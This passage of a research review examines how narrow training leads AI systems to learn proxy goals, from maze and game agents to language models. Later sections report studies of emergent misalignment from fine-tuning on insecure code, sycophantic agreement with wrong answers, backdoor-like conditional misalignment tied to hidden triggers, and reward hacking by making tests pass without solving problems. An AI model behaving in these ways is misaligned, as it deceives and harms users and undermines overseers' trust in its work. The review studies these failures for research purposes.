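To test this, the researchers added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from recent behaviour, at first improved at the icy maze, then got worse as they settled into fixed routes, while still doing well in the original maze. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, continued to do well in both. When the researchers cut this store from 100,000 experiences to the most recent 10,000, these agents also got worse on the ice.

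Early in training, the agents in the original maze wandered along many routes, and on some of them location and signal disagreed. These counter-examples disappeared from the data as the agents' behaviour narrowed, and the PPO agents lost what they had learned from them. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones kept PPO from getting worse on the ice. Random actions were not enough in another of the games, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

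Suau and colleagues used deliberately simple grids and left open how common the problem is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, lists five earlier studies that reported evidence of it. Suau and colleagues also describe some earlier work in which agents learned to choose actions based on a timer or their own previous moves.

### When training without noise works better

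In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found cases in which adding variation to training did harm, although it ought to help if narrow experience causes these failures. They built 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout, some with random changes to the probabilities that determine what happens after each move. They compared two kinds of agent on the noisy games, one trained on the same noisy game and the other on the original game without the added noise.

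The agents trained without noise often scored higher. The effect is named for the idea that a tennis player may learn the basics better indoors, away from the wind. The effect also occurred with more meaningful changes. In PacMan, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

The effect disappeared in some variants, and Bono and colleagues linked this to what the agents had explored. When agents trained with and without noise had tried mostly the same actions in the same situations, those trained without noise did as well or better. When their experience differed more, training on the noisy game tended to work better. The association was modest, with rank correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. It fits the results of Suau and colleagues, in whose experiments random actions helped by taking agents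 into situations they had stopped visiting.

These results count against the simple advice to make training as varied as possible, or as similar as possible to deployment, but they do not show that an agent can do without counter-examples to a proxy goal. The noise changed the games' dynamics but not what earned a reward, so the better agent had learned the same goal more effectively in 1,000 games. Most of the agents also stored a separate value for every action in every situation. Such an agent cannot ignore the coin and attend to the wall, because it does not break situations into features. Bono and colleagues also tried a neural network, but they describe the extension to deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

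### From small games to larger systems

Experiments in a small game can prove that a kind of failure is possible and identify its cause. The CoinRun experiments changed only the coin's position, and the agent's behaviour changed with it. Doing the same with a large commercial model would be far harder, because nobody can retrain it dozens of times or list all the features that coincided in its training data.

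Such experiments give little evidence of how often the failure occurs. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. They propose measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they change, and how this fraction varies with model size.

At least one case arose by accident. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. Shah, Varma and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

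The CoinRun agent began with random weights and learned about coins only from the game, whereas a large language model has already trained on many texts about coins before it receives its first reward. This broader training might make some proxies less likely, but it did not prevent the shortcut in tool use. It may even have contributed, since the cues that worked best were already associated with web search.

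Large models also go through several stages of training, and an earlier stage can affect the goals an agent learns later. Brown and Young trained 96 of their maze agents first on one object and then on another. The agents often still favoured features of the first object, even when the second had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and valued the new object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, so the last task alone was not enough to predict what it would pursue in a new maze.

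## Variation across tasks and what its absence hides

In most of the games so far, the agent had one goal throughout training. The features that distinguish that goal from others the designer might set never changed, so the agent gained nothing by learning them.

### An instruction that never changes

Suppose a room contains a red key and a blue key. Every episode starts with the instruction "fetch the red key", and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the first key it picks up is red. An agent that follows the instruction earns full reward, and so does one that ignores the instruction and always picks up the red key first. If half the episodes instead start with "fetch the blue key" and reward picking up the blue key first, the agent that ignores the instruction loses half its reward.

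The table gives the average reward of three policies. In the last two columns, the two instructions are equally common.

| Policy | Always "red", both keys present | "Red" or "blue", both keys present | "Red" or "blue", only the named key present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the red key | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to any key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last column the instruction varies, but the agent can ignore it because the room alone shows what to fetch. Even with both keys present, every instruction begins with "fetch", so the verb never affects the reward, and an agent told to "avoid the blue key" might fetch it.

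### What one task leaves open

The same gap appears when a model predicts labels. Suppose each input has $m$ hidden features, such as the size and brightness of an object, and the label in task $t$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$y_t = w_{t1}z_1 + w_{t2}z_2 + \dots + w_{tm}z_m$$

A single task requires a model to learn only one combination of the features. If the label is size plus brightness, an object of size 3 and brightness 1 has the same label as one of size 1 and brightness 3, so a model that cannot distinguish them can still do this task without errors. A second task, in which the label is size minus brightness, gives these objects the labels 2 and −2, so a model that does both tasks has to distinguish them.

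Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a much larger model trained on one task. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence of planetary positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The orbits follow from Newton's law of gravitation,

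$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

so the researchers then trained the model further to predict the force $F$ on a planet. It did this poorly for our own solar system, given 1% of the true forces as training data. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. They found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not contain the distance $r$ at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

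Part of this failure may come from the data. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contain little information about that mass, even though the force is proportional to it. This would not explain why the distance was missing, because the distance can be calculated from the positions.

Another of their experiments, on the board game Othello, shows more clearly what the training task preserved. Networks trained to predict the next move from a record of the game chose a legal move about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves are like the two objects with the same label, because a network can predict a legal move without telling them apart.

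Vafa and colleagues did not compare training on one task with training on several, so their study does not show that more tasks would have led the model to Newton's law. They cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravitation, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the transformer's failure as unclear and investigates the role of inductive biases.

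### What several tasks can fix

Put the weights of $m$ tasks in a matrix $U$, with one row per task. Suppose a model predicts all the labels perfectly using its own features $\hat z$ and its own weights $\hat U$. Then

$$Uz = \hat U \hat z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = U^{-1}\hat U\,\hat z = L\hat z$$

The inverse exists if the tasks' weights are linearly independent, meaning no task's weights are a weighted sum of the others'. In that case, the model has learned the true features up to a linear mixing $L$. For example, it may have learned the sum and difference of size and brightness instead of size and brightness themselves.

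Mixing features does no harm when a new task has plenty of data, because the task's weights can undo it. With little data, it can do a lot of harm. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) simulated a task in which only 5 of 100 features affected the label. With 25 training examples, a method that favors solutions with few features explained more than half of the variance in the label when the features were separate, and almost none when they were mixed.

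They also proved that sparse tasks, which each depend on few features, can remove the mixing. If a task depends only on size, a model with mixed features needs two of them to predict the label, while a model with separate features needs one. The method therefore looks for shared features that let every task's predictor fit its labels using no more features than the task depends on.

Three assumptions reduce the ambiguity to a linear mixing:

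- Different values of the weighted sum lead to different distributions of the label.
- There are $m$ inputs whose feature vectors are linearly independent.
- There are $m$ tasks whose weights are linearly independent.

Two more assumptions guarantee that the learned features match the true ones, apart from their order and scale:

- Among tasks that use the same features, the weights vary freely, so no fixed linear relation between them holds with positive probability.
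- For each feature, the tasks that do not use it together use all the others.

The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues show why a few may not be enough with three tasks whose labels are $z_1+z_2$, $z_1+z_3$ and $z_2+z_3$. Define new features $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ by

$$z_1 = 3u_1 - u_2 - u_3, \qquad z_2 = -u_1 + u_2 + 3u_3, \qquad z_3 = u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3$$

The labels are then $2u_1+2u_3$, $4u_1+2u_2$ and $4u_2+4u_3$. Each task still uses exactly two features, so sparsity does not favor the true features over the mixed ones.

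The assumption about inputs is the most important one for spurious features. If every cow stands on grass and nothing else does, the outline and grass features are equal in every picture, so the feature vectors cannot be linearly independent. Adding more tasks on the same pictures does not help. For example, the answer to "name the ground" always matches the answer to "name the animal". The data needs pictures in which the two features differ, such as a cow on sand.

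The theorem's weights describe how the features predict the label in the training data, so even when the assumptions hold, they do not show which features are stable. In the noisy digits of Lin and colleagues, for example, colour would have its own weight even in the world where shape is the defining feature.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes that differ in six known ways, such as the colour of the wall and the size of the object. Each task had 50 images, and its label was a noisy weighted sum of a random subset of the six factors. After matching each learned feature to a true factor, they found an average correlation of 0.99 with a penalty that favours sparse predictors and 0.63 with no penalty. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the sparsity penalty still gave 0.96, while a penalty that shrinks weights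 without removing any gave 0.79.

They then deliberately broke the last assumption. When the tasks always used the factors in the same fixed pairs, the match remained reasonably good. When every task used all six factors, the sparse penalty worked badly, and worse than the shrinking one. The models still predicted the labels well in all these cases, so accuracy on held-out data can't be used to choose how strong the penalty should be.

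### Many tasks that one rule can solve

Adding tasks helps only if they vary the right feature, and the new tasks can bring in spurious features of their own. Both problems appear in meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found that a model can do very well on the training tasks without using the examples that come with each task.

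Yin and colleagues ran one of their tests on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each task, the model gets one labelled example of each of 20 characters and has to label new drawings of them. Researchers usually reshuffle the labels for every task, so a character might be number 3 in one task and number 17 in the next. Yin's team instead gave each training character one permanent label. They divided 1,200 characters into 20 groups of 60, one group per label, and built each task by picking one character from each group.

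This allows $60^{20}$ different tasks, more than $10^{35}$, but a network can solve them all by memorising each character's label. A network trained with MAML, a standard method that adjusts a network to each task's examples, did so. It labelled 99.2% of drawings in the training tasks correctly before any adjustment. On new characters it scored 7.8% after adjustment, where guessing would give 5%.

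Formally, a model has completely memorised the training tasks if

$$I(\hat y^*;\, \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $\mathcal{D}$ is the task's own examples, $x^*$ is a new input, $\hat y^*$ is the prediction for it, and $\theta$ is what the model learned from all the training tasks. The condition means that, given the input and $\theta$, the task's examples have no effect on the prediction. The room that contains only the key named in the instruction is a similar case.

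Yin and colleagues discourage memorising by limiting how much information the network can store in the weights it does not adjust for each task. Accuracy on new Omniglot characters rose to 83.3%. On photographs with five classes and one example of each, the gain was smaller, from 26.3% to 43.6%, and simply choosing the most similar example gave 41.1%.

Reshuffling labels supplies counter-examples across tasks, because the same drawing now has different right answers in different tasks. But this isn't always possible. In another experiment, each task was to estimate how far a particular object had turned from its standard position. A network could memorise the standard positions of the 50 training objects, and angles can't be shuffled the way class numbers can. The same problem applies to a system that prescribes medicine, where each patient is a task and the patient's history is the task's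 data. A system that memorised the patients in its training data could ignore their histories, and would then adapt badly to a new patient.

An experiment with sine waves shows how extra tasks can introduce a shortcut. Each task was a wave with its own height, and MAML and another standard method both learned new waves easily from a few points. The researchers then added a code to the input that identified the wave's height. Both methods relied on this code and did badly on new waves, for which the code was random. With only one wave to learn, the code would have been constant and useless as a shortcut. The web-search cue in the experiments by Yang and colleagues similarly predicted the right tool only because training mixed factual questions with mathematics.

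### How many tasks are enough

When no simple rule solves every task, the number of tasks can determine whether a model memorises them or learns a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues measured this for in-context learning in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). A model learning in context does a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Each task in the study was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt contained up to 16 inputs $x_j$ with noisy outputs $y_j = w\cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j$, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it.

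The researchers varied the number $M$ of different weight lists used in training. For any $M$, the best strategy on the training tasks is to remember all the lists and average them according to how well they fit the prompt:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For new tasks from the same source, the best strategy is ridge regression, which calculates the weights from the prompt alone:

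$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards the second formula, ridge regression. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks depended on a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra training eventually moved the model away from ridge regression, while above it, the model moved closer. More data from too few tasks can therefore make a model worse at new tasks.

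Above the threshold, memorising the lists would still have given a lower training error, but the transformer's inductive bias led it to the more general method. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights in each task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold. Enlarging a small network raised it, presumably because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

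Later work confirms most of this. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift from memorising to generalising in regression, classification and a game of guessing the contents of urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition remains when the training tasks are spread unevenly across directions, and that where it occurs does not depend on the test tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that inputs with more dimensions require more tasks.

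The effect of longer training is less settled. Raventós and colleagues trained small models four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that with an intermediate number of tasks, a model may first generalise and later switch to memorising. The time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. A model that seems safely general might therefore switch if trained longer. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical number of tasks the switch never happens, and two ways of estimating that number gave consistent results.

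### How different the tasks must be

Raventós and colleagues always drew new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when new tasks come from a different distribution. Their tasks were lists of ten weights, which they treated as directions in ten-dimensional space. In training, they used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, where 180° would include every direction, but they drew a new direction for every prompt, so the supply of tasks was unlimited.

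Models trained on a narrow range of tasks did well on new tasks inside that range but failed outside it, even when the number of training tasks was unlimited. They did equally well on all tasks, including those in nearly the opposite direction, only when the angle defining the training range reached about 120°, or about 135° with noisy outputs.

In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. So the models generalised fully only when few directions were missing from training. They showed some ability beyond their training range with much narrower ranges. Once the range reached 45°, which covers less than 1% of all directions, they did better on distant tasks than an ideal learner that assumes every task lies inside the training range.

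Models trained on narrow ranges also benefited from specialising. Within their range, they needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the direction.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to see how the range and the number of tasks interact. Models trained on few tasks fitted only those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks within that range. Handling tasks outside the training range required both many tasks and a wide range.

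### Many kitchens or many partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of variation in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver food together. An agent that always practises with the same partner in the same kitchen can settle into a private convention, such as always walking clockwise. The usual remedy is to vary the partner. Jha and colleagues instead paired the agent only with a copy of itself and varied the kitchen, using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable layouts.

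The agent trained on many kitchens was compared with agents from two methods that vary the partner's behaviour in a single kitchen. FCP trains an agent with a population of partners, and E3T makes the partner act partly at random while the agent learns to predict its moves. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps. On 100 new layouts with unfamiliar partners, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero every time, while the agent trained on many kitchens cooperated successfully. It also had the highest average score with unfamiliar artificial partners on the game's five standard layouts, even though only the other agents had trained on those layouts.

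The results were more mixed when eighty people played with the agents on two of the standard layouts. The agent trained on many kitchens scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T. But participants rated it above both on seven measures of cooperation, and it collided with them least often.

The zero scores fit the objection that variation must be of the right kind, since training in one kitchen doesn't prepare an agent for another, however many partners it trains with. But varying the kitchen also helped with new partners, which would be unexpected if agents only learned to handle the kind of variation they trained on. This is probably because a fixed sequence of moves stops working when the stove is somewhere else, so the agent has to respond to where things are, including the other player.

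Jha and colleagues call each layout a task, but all the layouts share the same rules and reward, so they are better described as many environments for one task. As with the CoinRun levels, training on more layouts teaches the agent little about a feature that is the same in all of them. For instance, the agent never had to attend to what a customer ordered, because the goal was always the same.

Further training on a single kitchen also partly reversed the benefit of varied kitchens. After 100 million more training steps on one standard layout, the agent cooperated better with new partners on that layout but worse on the 100 new layouts.

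## Language models trained on one kind of data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very wide range of text. They then train it on much smaller datasets, each made for one purpose and often written to one set of instructions. Such a dataset can be a single environment, although the model has already learned a good deal about the features in it from pretraining.

### Cues in tests of reading

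Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the main datasets, paid workers read each premise and wrote hypotheses of all three kinds. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "never" became a sign of contradiction. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier could often choose the right label from the hypothesis alone, although the right label depends on the premise too. They used the term "annotation artefacts" for such by-products of the writing process.

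A year later McCoy and colleagues published HANS, which tests whether models rely on a different cue, word overlap. A hypothesis that follows from its premise tends to reuse the premise's words, so a model can do well by checking for overlap. All the pairs in HANS have high overlap, but in half of them the hypothesis does not follow. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on overlap scores about 50%.

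*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text, and a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a particular label. To test whether a trained classifier relies on a pattern, another language model edits the text to remove it while preserving the meaning. If the classifier then gives the associated label a clearly lower probability, it was relying on the pattern.

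They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two classifiers from 2018 and 2019. Of the ten patterns the search selected from a standard inference dataset, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The strength of a correlation did not determine whether the models used it. Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had ten times the usual odds of carrying one label, but neither model relied on this pattern. On two collections of film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns affected BERT's predictions, although all of them correlated with the label. Showing that a model uses a cue therefore requires testing the model as well as finding the cue in the data.

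### Restaurant reviews without exceptions

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built a training set without counter-examples. They started from restaurant reviews with sentiment scores and kept only the positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and the negative reviews that did not. A model could therefore fit the data by judging the sentiment or by checking for a mention of ambiance. The test set was 4,279 reviews in which the two rules disagreed.

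After fine-tuning on the filtered reviews, open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the ambiance rule on an average of 40.3% of the test reviews. Some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes, since mixed reviews are hard to score. Spotting a mention of ambiance is easier than judging a whole review, but the models did not follow this cue on most reviews. By contrast, the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured shapes relied almost entirely on the easiest feature. Pretraining had probably made sentiment easy for the language models to extract too.

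Africa and Mani then applied consistency training, which needs no new human labels and trains a model to give consistent answers across samples, answer formats or versions of a prompt. Reliance on the ambiance rule fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half, so the training had no systematic effect. One of the seven methods lowered reliance by 13.2 percentage points on average and another raised it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically significant. Reliance fell in nine of ten runs on the largest models, but each condition had only one random seed.

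Consistency training unsurprisingly did not reliably help, because a model's own answers contain no outside information about which rule is right. If the model scores a review by whether it mentions ambiance, training on that score reinforces the mistake.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 20 arithmetic examples in which a user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so the examples did not distinguish checking the answer from agreeing with the user. Afterwards the models agreed with 77.6% of incorrect answers on average. Consistency training usually made this worse, and it reduced the agreement in only 43 of 174 runs.

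Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency strengthens agreement because agreement is a habit that stays stable across samples and formats. The effect also depended on the model's earlier training. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version.

### Coincidences between datasets

Training data that combines many datasets can still lack counter-examples for a behaviour. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, may use one dataset to teach coding, another for refusals and a third for mathematics. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each dataset's wording and formatting can become cues for the behaviour it teaches.

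Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data, is a clear case. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught it to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of those prompts asked when someone invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers rejected the premise. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true premises in questions with the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

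To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. The models made fewer wrongful denials when the researchers removed the rejections or added questions with true premises, which were counter-examples to the rule "deny any claim in this format". The models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises in every case.

Other coincidences involved style. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded requests with code nobody had asked for. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and most of the answers in that dataset used a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it makes up the library's output.

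When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems had not removed this habit. Similarly, irrelevant cues triggered web searches in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

An automated search by Murray and colleagues found comparable failures in commercial models from late 2025, including versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. For example, when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. The search repeatedly refines prompts that provoke a failure, so its results do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The companies have not published their training data, so nobody outside them can confirm the causes as the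 researchers did for Tülu 3.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The lightning-rod mistake was limited to cases similar to the examples that caused it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them, and the model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice.

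Training a model on insecure code creates another identification problem, because the code fits both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the general rule "harm the user". The training examples are all coding tasks, and both rules give the same answers on every one. The data therefore do not determine how the model should answer a question about history or marriage.

The wording of the request affects which rule a model learns. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, for instance to teach a security class. These models showed almost no misalignment on the standard test questions. Supplying insecure code to a teacher who wants it is helpful, so the general rule "harm the user" no longer fits the examples.

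Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models usually learn the broad solution when a narrow one also fits the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that Soligo's group found separate directions in a model's internal activity for the two solutions, and that fine-tuning led to the broad one by default. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to the broad solution fitting the examples with a smaller change to the model and being more stable when disturbed. This resembles the preference for colour over shape, which also survived large disturbances to a network's weights.

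To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added questions from other subjects and penalised the model for changing its original answers to them. The bad medical advice alone could not show that the lesson should be limited to medicine. Somebody had to decide that, and then train the model on examples from other subjects.

### Mixed data and hidden conditions

A model trained on a mix of harmful and harmless examples can pass general tests but still give misaligned answers to questions that resemble the harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if they were for fish and were harmless otherwise. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers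 were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry.

The harmless recipes were counter-examples to the rule "always do harm", and they restricted the harmful behaviour to certain contexts, but within those contexts it still extended well beyond recipes. The training data contained no harmless answer to a question about the sea, so the data fit both a rule of doing harm only in fish recipes and a rule of doing harm in anything connected with fish.

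Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Adding an instruction to write the answer as a Python string raised misalignment to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%.

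In this mixture, the bad examples look like code and the good ones look like conversation, so format perfectly predicts which behaviour training rewards. The developer may want good behaviour everywhere, but no example shows a good answer in a coding format. The code in Yin and colleagues' sine-wave experiment was the same kind of shortcut.

Training GPT-4o on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of them, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions with the coding instruction, which was far lower than before but still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

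Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem requested. This is meant to teach the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model was then misaligned under other instructions too, including one to be direct and honest. In a related experiment, a model whose training had linked a persona to an instruction to adopt one took on that persona when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

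All the inoculated examples had an instruction of this general form, so the training data did not establish whether the instruction's meaning mattered or only its form and some of its words. Misalignment was less common when models trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues also report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where the model trained on its own answers and those answers included reasoning.

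### How far the lesson spreads

"Broad" misalignment spreads unevenly across prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt, using the model's representations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

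These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. The test also used only prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Even so, the result suggests that developers could estimate before training where harmful behavior is likely to spread.

Part of this distance comes from format. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to requests for advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on the standard questions as the advice versions with the same content. Those questions resemble requests for advice more than programming tasks, so a model trained on code may look safer partly because the test is further from its training data.

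A model can apply a lesson too broadly even when its training examples are harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on behaviour that was right in its own setting. They then asked the models questions from a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers as a range across the four models.

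| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Keeping and sharing research data or open-source code | Handling users' personal data | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | Advice on people's physical safety | 6.3–25.8 | 17.0–31.4 |

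In the second row, no training example involves private data, so "keep the data" and "keep the data unless it is private" give the same answer on every example. Privacy is a constant feature, like daylight in the cow photographs.

The researchers deliberately worded the test questions like the training examples. Rewording them lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but not to its original level. General safety tests showed little change because the bad behaviour was mostly limited to the subject of the training examples.

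General safety data did not reliably reduce the misalignment either, even when Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 safe answers on other subjects to the roughly 1,000 privacy-related training examples. Adding good answers from the missing setting reduced it substantially. As with the invention questions in Tülu 3, the examples that helped were those that varied the feature in question.

### Safety training in conversation only

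The same gap can arise when a developer trains a model to be safe. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making software tests pass without solving the problem. A model that learned to do this in Anthropic's production training environments also became misaligned in other ways.

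They then gave it standard safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in conversational tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model takes several steps to complete a task. Because the safety training rewarded good behaviour only in conversation, a model that behaved well everywhere would have earned the same reward as one that behaved well only in conversation.

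The 70% is the highest figure across the agentic tests, so the training carried over to some extent. The choice of tests also matters. The safety training was all conversational, so a perfect score on conversational tests is little evidence of how the model acts as an agent.

### Detectors trained on one kind of sentence

Researchers have also tried to tell from a model's internal activations whether it treats a statement as true. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The sentences used to train a probe can leave it unclear whether the probe detects truth or another feature that correlates with truth in those sentences.

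Levinstein and Herrmann demonstrated this in their 2023 paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that worked on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Spain". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure the following year in *Truth is Universal*. They found that a model's activity $a$ for a simple statement is approximately

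$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ represents truth in general. The direction $t_P$ also separates true statements from false ones, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

If every training statement is affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the difference between true and false lies along $t_G + t_P$. A probe trained on them therefore learns the sum. Suppose that it uses exactly this direction and that the topic average has been subtracted. Its score for a negated statement is then

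$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe labels true negations false and false negations true. Training on more affirmative statements would not help, because $p$ would still be 1 in all of them. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the contributions of $t_P$ cancel on average and the probe can find $t_G$.

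Even when a collection of statements varies negation, a probe might detect popular belief instead of truth, because most of the true statements are also widely believed and most of the false ones are not. Separating the two would require statements that are true but widely doubted or false but widely believed.

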